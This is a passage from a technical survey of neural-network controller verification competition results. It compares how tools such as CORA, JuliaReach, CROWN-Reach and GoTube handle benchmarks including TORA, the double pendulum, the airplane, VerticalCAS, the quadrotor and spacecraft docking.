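The simple version suffers badly from the wrapping effect. TORA's smaller starting ranges for position and speed are 0.02 wide. If the limits of the cart's motion grow by a factor of e^t, they are about 3 apart after 5 seconds, ten times the width of the target. For TORA, immrax therefore uses polytopes (sets with flat faces) instead of boxes. It follows one central run, linearises the system around it and lets the faces turn with the motion. CROWN bounds the network with parallel upper and lower functions. These TORA proofs, like all of immrax's, assume continuous feedback.

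### GoTube's statistical tube

GoTube simulates runs from sampled points of a ball around the initial set's centre and measures how far they move away from the central run. It does not enclose neurons or carry a set from one period to the next. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to bound the states that a trained controller visits, GoTube estimates from the samples how quickly neighbouring runs can separate. This estimate gives every sampled point a cap, a patch of starting states whose runs should also remain inside the tube. GoTube adds samples until the probability that the caps cover the worst starting state is high enough.

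GoTube starts over from the initial ball at each time step, so errors do not accumulate and the wrapping effect does not arise. It can first run quickly at low confidence, then raise the confidence only if the result is "verified". In 2024 it verified TORA's three instances in 1.4 to 5 seconds.

The 2024 results have a confidence level of 90 percent, which means that if the procedure were repeated many times with new random samples, at least 90 percent of the tubes should contain all the runs. It does not mean that 90 percent of the starting states are safe, and it allows a wrong "verified" verdict in up to one case in ten. The risk that at least one verdict is wrong grows with the number of results. GoTube verified 15 instances on their full initial sets. If the errors were independent and as frequent as the confidence level permits, the chance that all 15 tubes are valid would be only 21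 percent.

The actual error rate seems to be lower, since CROWN-Reach proved 14 of the 15 properties in the same year, all except cart-pole. For TORA and several other problems, GoTube computes the tube only at selected moments, and the confidence level does not cover the times in between. The organisers warned that comparing GoTube with the sound tools may be unfair.

### Tools that have left the competition

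Six tools took part in earlier editions but have not returned since 2022 or before, and some of their ideas live on in others.

- Sherlock fits a polynomial to samples of the whole network's behaviour and then bounds the error of the fit.
- ReachNN* does the same with Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function. Wang and colleagues say that methods of this sort cannot handle more than a few state variables, because they have to sample the whole input space.
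- Verisig exploits the fact that a sigmoid or tanh curve solves a simple differential equation. It turns the network into a dynamical system and analyses it together with the plant. Each neuron becomes an extra state variable, which makes the analysis slow.
- POLAR passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It uses Bernstein polynomials for neurons that are not smooth and keeps part of the error in symbolic form to reduce wrapping.
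- OVERT encloses the plant's curved functions between piecewise linear ones and turns the whole question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.
- VenMAS also uses such programs, and its developers designed it for settings where something besides the network makes choices, such as the pilot in VerticalCAS.

Kochdumper and colleagues collected published verification times for a TORA cart controlled by a sigmoid network. ReachNN* took 13,402 seconds, Verisig took 136 seconds, and CORA's new method took 1 second. The times were measured on different computers, but a factor of 13,000 is too large to come from the hardware alone.

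According to the same paper, the error intervals of POLAR's Taylor models grow quickly. Wang and colleagues, who develop POLAR, show how this can happen using two cubic approximations of the sigmoid curve, one with a maximum error of 0.0002 and the other 0.00024. After each is combined with an uncertain input, the more accurate one leaves an error interval almost twice as wide, about 0.094 against 0.051. POLAR therefore computes both kinds of approximation and chooses between them only after the combination.

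### Splitting and its cost

Every sound method loses precision as the set grows, so developers often split the initial set into boxes. The tool then has to verify every box to prove the property.

Smaller boxes reduce the approximation error of each neuron. Halving a ReLU neuron's input range halves the thickness of JuliaReach's band, and halving a smooth neuron's range cuts the error of a straight-line approximation to about a quarter. In ReLU networks, smaller boxes also leave more neurons with an input range that excludes zero, and these neurons need no approximation.

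The drawback of splitting is the number of boxes. Halving every variable's range gives 16 boxes for TORA's four variables, but 4,096 for a system with 12, such as the quadrotor. Developers therefore choose which variables to split. For the ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach splits only the cart's position and speed, into 4 and 3 parts, giving 12 boxes. JuliaReach splits all four variables, into 4, 4, 3 and 5 parts, giving 240 boxes. Choosing the splits by hand takes some trial and error, which the running times do not include. CORA's developers used a recursive variant, which keeps splitting as needed, for the harder navigation controller.

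The boxes are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel. CROWN-Reach does this, but JuliaReach analyses its boxes one after another. If JuliaReach's work were split perfectly across the 64 cores of the competition's server, its time on the ReLU controller would fall from 66 seconds to about one.

### The latest results

The table gives the times in seconds that Sasaki and colleagues report for 2026, and NNV's times from 2025, when Manzanas Lopez and colleagues last reported on it. The server was the same in both years. All the times are for "verified" verdicts.

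| Tool | ReLU controller | ReLU/tanh controller | Sigmoid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 (12 boxes) | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| CORA | 9.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| JuliaReach | 65.6 (240 boxes) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| NNV (2025) | 25.0 | 63.5 (768 boxes) | 118.3 (384 boxes) |

Among the three tools that model sample-and-hold control in 2026, CROWN-Reach is the fastest with the ReLU controller and the slowest with the other two controllers. JuliaReach is the slowest with the ReLU controller and by far the fastest with the other two.

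JuliaReach's extra time on the ReLU instance comes almost entirely from the number of boxes. Its developers say it needs 240 because the approximation error with the ReLU controller is hard to control. Each box takes 0.27 seconds, about twice the time for one of the small controllers. The ReLU instance also has twice as many control periods, so the time per box is in line with the other instances.

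JuliaReach needs so many boxes for the ReLU controller because that controller's initial set has about 400 times the volume of the one for the small controllers. After the split, each box is 0.025 by 0.025 by 0.033 by 0.02, almost the same size as the small controllers' whole initial set, which is 0.02 by 0.02 by 0.03 by 0.02. JuliaReach seems to handle sets of roughly this size easily and to lose precision on larger ones. CROWN-Reach can use boxes with 20 times the volume, which fits its closer tracking of the link between state and input.

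It is harder to explain why CROWN-Reach is slow on the small controllers, and its developers give no reason. Start-up time cannot be the cause, because the tool verifies the single pendulum in 0.65 seconds. The cause may be more precise settings for the plant analysis, since the set has to fit inside a target only 0.3 wide. The difference in time between the two small controllers probably means little, because the ReLU/tanh controller was the slower one in 2025.

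CORA's running times follow the size of the task more closely. The ReLU controller has five times as many neurons and twice as many periods as the others, and CORA takes two to four times as long on it. Its developers mention no splitting for TORA.

NNV had the opposite difficulty from JuliaReach. In 2025 its developers reported no split for the ReLU controller but hundreds of boxes for the small controllers, even though their initial set is tiny. The property is a more likely cause than the type of neuron. Staying between −2 and 2 leaves room for a loose enclosure, whereas reaching the target requires the whole computed set to fit into a square with sides of 0.3. The type of neuron cannot be the main reason, because the ReLU/tanh controller, which needed the most boxes, has ReLU neurons everywhere except at its output.

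## Double pendulum and airplane, where controllers fail

All three TORA controllers meet their requirements. Apart from VerticalCAS, only the double pendulum and the airplane have a controller that the tools have shown to break its current requirement under sample-and-hold control. The controllers for both problems were trained by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a network learns to copy an existing controller from recorded examples. This training rewards closeness to the examples, so it does not ensure that the network respects the limits the competition checks. The single pendulum's network was trained the same way, however, and meets its current requirement.

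### What counts as a falsification

Because an ordinary simulation is inexact, CORA and JuliaReach use validated simulation to refute a property. They start from a single state and compute a set that contains the true run, with the same kind of analysis that they apply to a whole initial set. If this set is entirely outside the limits at some moment, the violation is certain.

CORA finds its starting states by random simulation, while JuliaReach's developers choose the state themselves, usually a corner of the initial set, and stop the analysis at the first violation. CORA's standard has risen. Its violations in the 2022 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues were based on ordinary simulations alone, but the reports since 2024 describe the extra step.

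CROWN-Reach simulates the system from sampled starting states and reports a run that leaves the limits. The simulation has no error bounds, so such a run is strong evidence of a violation but not proof. This matters little for the double pendulum and the airplane, because CORA and JuliaReach have proved a violation wherever CROWN-Reach reports one.

Even a validated violation guarantees only that the closed loop fails from at least one starting state, so a controller that fails from a single corner of the initial set gets the same verdict as one that fails from every state in it.

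### The airplane

The airplane's 12 state variables give its position, velocity, roll, pitch and yaw angles, and how fast it rotates about each axis. Every 0.1 seconds the network sets six inputs, a force and a turning moment for each of the three axes. These inputs include the aerodynamic forces, and the mass, gravity and moments of inertia (the resistance to rotation) all equal 1. For 2 seconds, the sideways position and the three angles must stay between −1 and 1.

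The plane starts at position zero and is not rotating. Its three velocity components and three angles can each start anywhere from 0 to 1, where an angle of 1 radian is about 57 degrees. The initial set therefore touches the edge of the safe set, and a plane that starts with a pitch of exactly 1 breaks the requirement if its pitch increases at all.

Whether the pitch increases depends at first only on the network. Because the plane starts without rotation and its moments of inertia are equal, the equations reduce at the start to

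pitch acceleration = cos(roll) · M_y − sin(roll) · M_z,

where M_y and M_z are two of the moments that the network commands. From every starting state with a pitch of 1.0, the network must avoid making this expression positive. Similar conditions apply to roll and yaw.

A suitable controller could meet these conditions. For instance, a negative M_y with no other moment would at first raise none of the three angles. The trained network does not meet them. In 2022, JuliaReach's developers started the plane from the corner where all three velocities and all three angles are 1, and the pitch immediately exceeded its limit. POLAR's developers proved the property false from the same corner in 0.1 seconds.

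JuliaReach's developers ignored the pitch violation to get a less trivial result. From the same corner, the sideways position also left its limits, then −0.5 to 0.5, within four control periods. The organisers widened these limits to −1 to 1 in 2024, and the violation has since taken up to seven periods, or 0.7 seconds.

This second violation does not depend on the initial set touching the limits. At the corner, the plane's velocity and angles give it a sideways speed of 1.27 per second. At that speed it would pass the limit of 1 after 0.79 seconds, but it does so within 0.7 seconds, so its sideways speed must increase. A steady sideways deceleration of 0.81 would have stopped it just short of the limit.

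The property has thus been known to be false since at least 2022. Widening the sideways limits could not have made it true for this network, because the organisers left the angle limits and the initial set unchanged. Every tool with an airplane result from 2024 to 2026 reports a violation, but the evidence varies in strength. immrax has no result on this problem.

| Tool | Latest time | Evidence | What it guarantees |
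|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 6.8 s (2026) | A random run, enclosed in a computed set | A violation exists |
| JuliaReach | 1.9 s (2026) | A run from the corner, enclosed in a computed set | A violation exists |
| CROWN-Reach | 6.1 s (2026) | A simulated run from a sampled state | No strict guarantee, though an error is unlikely |
| NNV | 36 s (2025) | A set computed from a small part of the initial set | A violation exists if the whole set leaves the limits at some moment |
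| GoTube | 1.9 s (2024) | A statistical tube that breaks the limits at the first time step | No guarantee, because the tube may contain states that no run reaches |

NNV's violation probably involves the edge of the initial set. A close-up of NNV's result in the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues covers roll angles from 0.99 to 1.01, around the limit.

GoTube's verdict is correct, but possibly by luck. A starting ball that contains the initial box must extend beyond the box's faces, which here means it includes angles above 1.0. The tube could therefore exceed the limits before the plane moves, whatever the controller does.

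### The double pendulum

The double pendulum consists of two links, one on top of the other, each 0.5 long with a mass of 0.5 at its end. The network sets two torques to bring the links upright. The four state variables are the links' angles from the vertical and their angular speeds. All four start between 1.0 and 1.3, so both links initially lean 57 to 74 degrees and are falling outwards.

The problem has two controllers, which the reports call "less robust" and "more robust". The table shows what each must do and the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues.

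| | "Less robust" controller | "More robust" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for all four variables | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Time under study | 1 second | 0.4 seconds |
| Control period | 0.05 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| CORA | Unknown (5.6 s) | Falsified (5.6 s) |
| CROWN-Reach | Verified (67 s, 225 boxes) | Falsified (1.2 s) |
| JuliaReach | Verified (825 s, 72 boxes) | Falsified (0.4 s) |

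The "more robust" controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but they must meet different properties, and the "more robust" one has the tighter limits. For example, a link at an angle of 1.3 radians that is falling outwards at 1.3 radians per second has to stop within 0.2 radians to stay below 1.5. That takes a steady deceleration of about 4.2 radians per second squared. With a limit of 2 radians, about 1.2 is enough. The "more robust" controller is also checked over a shorter time, but this helps it only by excluding what happens after 0.4 seconds.

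The verdicts therefore do not show which controller is better, and the reports never test both on the same property. An older plot by POLAR's developers suggests that the "less robust" controller would also fail the other one's property. In that run, which starts from the corner where every variable is 1.3, the first link's angular speed appears to rise above the tighter limit of 1.5.

### The failure from the corner

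CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both falsify the "more robust" controller, starting from the corner where every variable is 1.3. JuliaReach detects the violation within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds, near the end of the time horizon. This run would not have violated a requirement that covered only the first 0.3 seconds.

In this run, the controller probably pulls the first link back towards upright too fast, rather than letting the links fall over. CORA's developers plot the two angular speeds of their violating run, and the axis for the first link extends to −2, beyond the limit of −1.5. For its speed to go from 1.3 to −1.5 within 0.36 seconds, the link must accelerate towards upright at nearly 8 radians per second squared on average, almost twice the deceleration needed to stop it in time.

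Under the narrower limits of 2022, JuliaReach's developers found violations for both controllers. The "less robust" one broke its limits within 0.25 seconds when started from the highest corner, and the "more robust" one within 0.14 seconds when started from the lowest corner, where every variable is 1.0.

### The proof for the "less robust" controller

To verify this controller, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into 225 boxes, cutting each angle into 5 parts and each angular speed into 3. JuliaReach uses 72 boxes, cutting each angle into 2 parts, one angular speed into 3 and the other into 6. On TORA's ReLU controller, JuliaReach needed far more boxes than CROWN-Reach, 240 against 12.

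JuliaReach takes about 11 seconds for each of its larger boxes, compared with 0.27 seconds for a box in the TORA proof. Its developers set a much stricter error tolerance for the double pendulum, 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.03, and use polynomials of fifth instead of third order in time. These settings and the pendulum's more complicated equations probably account for much of the difference. CROWN-Reach averages 0.3 seconds per box, but it analyses many boxes at once.

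### What an unknown means beside a proof

CORA returns "unknown" for the "less robust" controller because its random runs found no violation and the set it computed was too large to prove the property. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both prove the property, so any part of CORA's set beyond the limits consists of states that never occur, as with NNV's result on the TORA cart in 2021. The "unknown" reflects CORA's precision with the settings its developers chose, and is not evidence against the controller or the two proofs.

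More computing time might change CORA's result. The analysis ended after 5.6 seconds, and CORA's developers don't mention splitting the initial set for this instance. For the harder navigation controller, they split it recursively, and CORA found a proof after nearly seven minutes.

Sometimes an "unknown" carries even less information. NNV's 2024 results list both double pendulum controllers as unknown with a time of 0 seconds, so apparently neither analysis was completed. In the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNV's developers omit both controllers from their table and attribute all their missing results to the tool's overapproximation. JuliaReach had already proved one controller's property true and the other's false in 2024.

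## VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance problem proved in simplified form

Five of the seven instances that the tools falsified in 2026 belong to VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The other two come from the double pendulum and the airplane. The VerticalCAS results are easy to misread because every violation occurs at least 20 seconds before the two aircraft could meet, and every proof from 2026 applies only to a pilot who follows a fixed rule.

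### The encounter and the nine networks

The problem statement calls the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. The intruder flies level towards the ownship and neither aircraft changes its horizontal speed, so three numbers describe the encounter: h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet; v, the ownship's climb rate; and τ, the seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are less than 100 feet (30 metres) apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

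Once a second, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories. Each advisory allows certain vertical accelerations, given here as fractions of g (32.2 feet per second squared).

| Advisory | Instruction | Accelerations the pilot may choose |
|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| DNC | Do not climb | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
| DND | Do not descend | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| DES1500 | Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
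| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | Strengthen the descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 | −g/3 |
| SCL1500, SCL2500 | Strengthen the climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 | g/3 |

If the advisory is the same as a second earlier and the climb rate already complies with it, the acceleration is zero.

Each of the nine networks corresponds to one previous advisory. If the last advisory was CL1500, the CL1500 network takes h, v and τ as inputs and computes a score for each of the nine advisories. The system issues the advisory with the highest score and uses that advisory's network one second later. This memory of the last advisory helps the system keep its advice consistent.

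Johnson and colleagues cite Julian and Kochenderfer's *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) for the system itself. Later that year, the two Stanford researchers described a slightly larger version in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, with 25 neurons per hidden layer instead of the 20 in the competition's networks. They first computed a table of scores for 36.4 million situations, in the style of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, and then trained the networks to imitate it. The networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time.

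### The pilot's free choice and its removal

If the pilot chooses acceleration a, the state after one second is

new h = h − v − a/2, new v = v + a, new τ = τ − 1.

The ownship must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder after each of the first ten seconds, whatever the pilot chooses. With three choices a second, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues chose the initial set as a potentially risky encounter in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020). The ownship is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The aircraft are 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the last advisory was COC.

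Akintunde and colleagues also limited the pilot to three evenly spaced accelerations from each range. In the original system, the pilot can choose any acceleration in the range.

Since 2020, the competition has allowed a further simplification that fixes the pilot's choice of acceleration at every step. Under the "middle" rule the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and under the "worst" rule, the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

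A violation under either rule also violates the original property, because the rule picks accelerations that the pilot is free to choose. But a proof under a rule covers only pilots who follow it, so it does not prove the original property.

### The eight verdicts

According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA and CROWN-Reach reached matching verdicts on each of the eight instances in 2026, and JuliaReach, which ran only the four "middle" instances, agreed with them on those.

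Simple arithmetic explains why three instances are safe and five are violated. In the run that Akintunde and colleagues examined, which starts at 22.5 feet per second, the networks advised CL1500 every second. If they do so throughout, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at s feet per second is

129 − s·k + a·k²/2

feet above it after k seconds. The "worst" acceleration is g/4 = 8.05, the weakest pull upwards, and the "middle" one is 7g/24 = 9.39. The table gives the smallest distance at any whole second.

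| Starting descent (feet per second) | "Middle" verdict | Smallest distance | "Worst" verdict | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | 108.8 feet | Verified | 106.1 feet |
| 22.5 | Verified | 102.8 feet | Falsified | 97.7 feet |
| 25.5 | Falsified | 94.8 feet | Falsified | 88.7 feet |
| 28.5 | Falsified | 85.8 feet | Falsified | 79.4 feet |

The formula reproduces all eight verdicts and shows why the two rules differ on only one climb rate. The ownship comes within 100 feet if it initially descends faster than 23.8 feet per second under the "middle" rule, or faster than 21.7 under the "worst" rule. Of the four rates, only 22.5 lies between these values.

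At that rate the "middle" proof is correct but misleading, because a slightly slower pilot violates the requirement. Even the "worst" violation depends on the starting altitude. The ownship stays just outside the limit if it starts 132 feet above the intruder, but not if it starts 131 feet above.

The property applies only at whole seconds, so in principle the ownship could dip below 100 feet between checks. By the same arithmetic, this does not happen in the safe instances. The lowest minimum among them in continuous time is 102 feet, for "middle" at 22.5.

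### Whether the worst step gives the worst outcome

The "worst" rule is based only on the next second. The worst choice for that second could in principle lead to a better result later, so a proof under this rule does not automatically cover the other choices.

As long as the advisory stays the same, the rule gives the worst outcome. Choosing an acceleration a at step j changes the altitude difference at a later step k by a·(k − j − ½). Since k − j − ½ is always positive, a stronger climb at any step increases the distance at every later step. Choosing the weakest climb every time therefore gives the smallest distance at all ten steps. For the same reason, the values between g/4 and g/3 that Akintunde and colleagues left out would not bring the ownship any closer.

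The argument fails if the pilot's choice changes the advice. For example, a strong climb might take the ownship far enough away that a network outputs COC a second earlier. The pilot may then accelerate downwards, and the ownship could end up closer to the intruder than after a weak climb that kept the CL1500 advisory. Ruling this out requires searching through all the pilot's possible choices.

VenMAS did this in 2020. It encodes the networks and every permitted acceleration in mixed-integer linear programs, so its proofs hold for any pilot who chooses among those accelerations. Johnson and colleagues report that it found the ownship stays out of the zone for all ten seconds when it starts at 19.5 feet per second. At 22.5 the ownship can be inside the zone after 3 seconds, at 25.5 after 2 to 4 seconds, and at 28.5 after 2 to 5 seconds. The formula with g/4 puts the ownship within 100 feet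 at exactly these times.

The "worst" rule therefore gives the right answer to the original question for these four climb rates. The property holds for 19.5 and fails for the other three. Only VenMAS's result proves that it holds for 19.5, because the later tools proved this only for two fixed rules.

VenMAS needed between 1.3 and 4.2 seconds per climb rate. In an earlier, much slower version of the same approach, Akintunde and colleagues solved a separate program for each sequence of choices, or 729 programs for six seconds of flight. Checking the sixth second for the climb rate of 19.5 took 797 seconds, even with eight processes in parallel. The competition's ten-second result shows that the free choice of acceleration can be analysed. The relaxation helps tools that were not designed to handle such choices.

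In 2020, NNV's developers reported that the system was unsafe for all four climb rates under both rules. This contradicts VenMAS's result for 19.5 and the later tools' results on three of the eight instances. The NNV text and captions also disagree about which rule each set of plots shows. NNV computes overapproximations, so its developers may have mistaken an overlap with the zone for a violation. Johnson and colleagues do not discuss the conflict with the other tools.

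### What the tools have to do

With the acceleration fixed, the tools have little to compute. The plant step is an addition, with no differential equation to approximate. The starting altitudes span four feet, and the climb rate is a single number. If the network gives the same advisory for the whole span, every state moves by the same amount, and the set is still four feet wide after ten seconds. Neither the wrapping effect nor the loss of the link between state and input can arise.

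The only real task is to show that the advisory is the same across the span. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores at each step and checks that one advisory always has the best score. JuliaReach verifies its two safe instances in 0.02 seconds or less.

Simulation is also more reliable here than for the double pendulum, because a simulated run is exact apart from rounding. Even the smallest violation is more than 2 feet past the limit, which is too much for rounding to explain, so CROWN-Reach's simulated violations are as convincing as validated ones.

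The problem is difficult because of its form, and the developers of CORA and JuliaReach had to write special code to handle it. The two tools' results therefore show that the underlying methods can handle small networks of this kind, but not that a user could give either tool a similar system and expect an answer.

### Two slips in the problem statement

The 2026 statement gives the target climb rates in feet per second, for example "at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer give 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The error was already in the paper by Akintunde and colleagues and has been in the competition since 2020.

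The unit matters only for deciding when the pilot already complies. An ownship that had to reach 1,500 feet per second would accelerate for all ten seconds, whereas one that had to reach 25 would stop accelerating after five to seven. All the violations occur before then, and in the safe instances the ownship is already climbing away from the intruder. The verdicts are therefore the same under either reading, provided that the networks keep advising a climb. The code on JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)* page multiplies the climb rate by 60 before the check, so its developers read the unit as feet per minute.

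The statement also leaves open which unit the networks expect for the climb rate. Julian and Kochenderfer list it in feet per minute. If the competition's networks expect the same unit, a tool that fed them feet per second would present a descent of 1,350 feet per minute as nearly level flight.

The other slip is a plus sign in the 2026 statement's equation for τ, the time to the encounter. With that sign, τ would grow from 25 to 35 seconds, although the text just before the equation describes it as decreasing. The 2020 statement and JuliaReach's page have the correct minus sign, and CORA's plots run from 25 seconds down to 15. Since τ is an input to the networks, a tool that followed the printed equation might get different advice.

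### A violation is not a near collision

The ten seconds end with τ at 15, when the aircraft still have 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The violations occur with 20 to 23 seconds left, when the ownship is within 100 feet of the intruder's height but far away from it horizontally. Akintunde and colleagues write only that the unsafe region may lead to a near collision "for small values of τ".

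VenMAS found that the ownship leaves the zone again in every case and stays out until the tenth second. In the steepest case, a descent of 28.5 feet per second with the slowest pilot, the ownship would pass about 630 feet above the intruder if the networks kept advising a climb. A "verified" verdict is limited in the same way, since it doesn't cover the 15 seconds that decide whether a near collision happens.

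Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into 653,600 cells and used a verifier that analyzes networks in isolation to find every advisory that could occur in each cell. Starting from all states with τ at 40 seconds, they then followed the reachable cells second by second. They counted a state as unsafe only once τ had reached zero. They continued for another 29 seconds, until the reachable set stopped changing, so the proof also covers all later times.

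They also varied the pilot's response. If a pilot who follows a CL1500 advisory accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when τ reaches zero. If the acceleration may differ from that by up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, the guaranteed distance falls to 101 feet. With a deviation of up to 6, it falls to 12 feet and the proof fails. The ranges for a deviation of 5 include every acceleration on the competition's list.

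Their system thus avoids near collisions even with pilots as slow as those who violate the competition's property. The proof does not carry over directly to the competition, which uses different networks and a different starting point. The proof starts 40 seconds before the encounter, or when an intruder appears at the edge of the altitude range, whereas the competition starts with 25 seconds left, the ownship 130 feet above the intruder and no advisory in force. Neither Akintunde and colleagues nor the competition reports have shown that the system would ever let the competition's starting situation arise.

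## Quadrotor, spacecraft docking and cart-pole, where some proofs cover only part of the initial set

The VerticalCAS proofs from 2026 restrict the pilot. On three other problems, some tools instead prove the property only for a smaller box of starting states inside the prescribed initial set. Such a proof is sound for the states it covers but leaves the property unproven for the others. The boxes range from a quarter of the full volume to a trillionth of it.

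### The quadrotor's climb

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Its 12 state variables are its position (north, east and altitude), three velocity components, the roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the rates at which it rotates. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons sets the thrust and two turning moments, one for roll and one for pitch. The quadrotor starts level and without rotation, with each component of its position and velocity between −0.4 and 0.4. Within 5 seconds, or 50 control periods, its altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06.

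As long as the quadrotor is level, the altitude follows a simple rule:

upward acceleration = u₁ / 1.4,

where u₁ is the thrust beyond what is needed to hover and 1.4 is the mass. The difficulty lies in the narrow target. One quadrotor may start at −0.4 and sinking, another at 0.4 and rising at 0.4 per second. Without any control the second one would enter the target range after 1.35 seconds and leave it at the top 0.3 seconds later. The controller has to lift the first and brake the second, and the computed set has to shrink from a width of 0.8 in altitude to 0.12.

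The problem statement by Sasaki and colleagues does not set a time by which the quadrotor must reach the required altitude range. The requirement cannot apply to the whole 5 seconds, because every starting altitude is below the range. On the weakest reading, the altitude has to be in range only at the end. The tools' developers do not report when their checks begin, so two "verified" results could be for slightly different properties.

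The statement also has two harmless errors. It has "attitude", the word for a craft's orientation, in place of "altitude". Its equation for yaw has a minus sign where the airplane's equations, in the same report, have a plus. The sign belongs to a term that contains the yaw rate, which stays at zero throughout. The network doesn't control yaw, and the quadrotor's moments of inertia for roll and pitch are equal, so nothing can start a rotation about that axis. The quadrotor therefore has, in effect, 11 state variables.

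### Three proofs for the full set and one for a trillionth of it

Three sound tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and POLAR, have proved the property for the full initial set. The table gives their running times in seconds. The developers measured the 2022 times on their own computers, and the times since 2024 come from the competition's server.

| Tool | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3,943 | 215 | 30 | 33 |
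| CROWN-Reach | Not entered | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
| POLAR | 647 | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered |
| GoTube (90 percent confidence) | Not entered | 8 | Not entered | Not entered |
| JuliaReach (reduced set only) | 14 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| NNV | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not entered |

CORA's first proof took over an hour. In the 2022 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CORA's developers wrote that it enclosed the first layer of neurons with quadratic curves and the later layers with straight lines, and did not split the initial set. CORA is now more than 100 times faster. New hardware may explain part of the speedup, but not the sevenfold gain between 2024 and 2025, when the server stayed the same. The most likely cause of that gain is that CORA's developers tuned the settings for every problem in 2025 to balance precision against time.

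POLAR needed its most computationally demanding settings for the quadrotor. It used time steps of 0.005 seconds, 20 per control period, which were its smallest on any problem. It approximated the neurons with fourth-order polynomials, compared with second-order on every other problem.

CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into 1,024 boxes. If its developers list the variables in the usual order, it cuts each of the three position coordinates into 8 parts and one of the velocity components into 2. The position does not appear on the right-hand side of the quadrotor's equations, so it affects the motion only through the network, which takes it as an input. The fine split is therefore probably meant to tighten the bounds on the network. Cutting a neuron's input range into eight reduces the error of CROWN-Reach's straight-line enclosure by a factor of about 64. CORA's curved enclosures fit sigmoid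 neurons better over wide ranges, which may be why CORA can do without the split.

In 2026, CROWN-Reach spent 93 percent of its total time on the quadrotor. It averaged 3.4 seconds per box over 1,024 boxes, about ten times as long as for the double pendulum, although it analysed many boxes at once in both cases.

JuliaReach's simulations indicate that the controller is correct, but the tool is not precise enough to prove it for the full initial set. Its developers report a proof for starting positions and velocities between −0.004 and 0.004. This range is 100 times narrower in each of six variables, so the proof covers one trillionth of the initial set's volume. It applies to a quadrotor that starts almost at rest and within 4 millimetres of one point in each direction.

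Splitting the full set into boxes of this size is not feasible. It would take a trillion boxes, and at 9.5 seconds per box, the competition's 64-core server would need about 4,700 years with every core busy. JuliaReach's developers have kept the reduced set the same since 2022, while loosening the error tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 and lowering the order of the polynomials in time from five to three. These changes made the proof only slightly faster, and the developers do not report whether it would also work for a larger set.

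Even the proofs for the full initial set assume that the quadrotor starts with all its angles and rotation rates at exactly zero, so they do not cover a quadrotor that starts tilted by even one degree.

### The docking problem and its speed limit

In the docking problem, an active spacecraft (the deputy) approaches a passive one (the chief) in orbit. The state consists of the deputy's position relative to the chief in two directions, sₓ and s_y, and the two velocities, vₓ and v_y. The plant is the simplest of the three in this section, since its equations are linear:

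v̇ₓ = 3n²sₓ + 2n·v_y + uₓ/12, v̇_y = −2n·vₓ + u_y/12.

The deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms, uₓ and u_y are the thrusts, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, about once every 102 minutes. For the starting states, the terms with n add up to less than 0.001 metres per second squared, so over 40 seconds the deputy moves almost as it would in empty space.

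A network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons sets the thrusts once a second. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. The deputy starts with sₓ and s_y each between 70 and 106 metres and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. For 40 seconds its speed must respect the limit

√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(sₓ² + s_y²).

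The speed limit falls as the deputy approaches the chief, down to 0.2 metres per second at the chief. The deputy starts at least 99 metres away and can cover only about 20 metres in 40 seconds at the permitted speeds, so the property covers part of the approach but not the docking.

The margin is smallest at the nearest corner of the initial set, where sₓ and s_y are both 70. The distance is 99 metres and the limit is

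0.2 + 2 · 0.001027 · 99 = 0.403.

The highest starting speed is 0.28 · √2 = 0.396 metres per second, which is 0.007 below the limit, a margin of less than 2 percent. At the farthest corner the limit is 0.508 and the margin is 15 times as large.

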